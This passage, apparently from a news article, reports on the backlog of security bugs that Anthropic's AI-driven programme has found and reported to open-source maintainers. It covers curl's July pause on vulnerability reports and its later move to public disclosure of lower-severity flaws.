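Maintainers are fixing more of the bugs that Anthropic reports, but new reports arrive faster. The number of reported bugs without a known fix rose from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Over the same period, the share of reports with a response from maintainers fell from 91% to 71%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic has removed duplicates, some reports were recent, and Anthropic may miss unannounced fixes.

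Checking the findings is also behind. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidates at the pace it had reported them until then. The outside firms reviewed about 4,500 findings between May and November. At that rate, they would need roughly three more years to review the rest, even if the models found nothing new.

Money and staff probably explain much of the difference between projects. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, fixed 423 security bugs in April. The 629 fixes in Anthropic's programme are spread over a year of findings and hundreds of projects, many run by volunteers. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

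Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because it let the maintainers rest and return to neglected work. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, while in April Stenberg had expected close to 50 for the whole year.

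Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users get the fix, but he sees no way to avoid it. When he described the November batch, 11 of the identified bugs were still open, and the maintainers hadn't yet looked at another 23 ordinary bugs in the same email. He thinks curl could reasonably reconsider taking part if later batches are as trivial.
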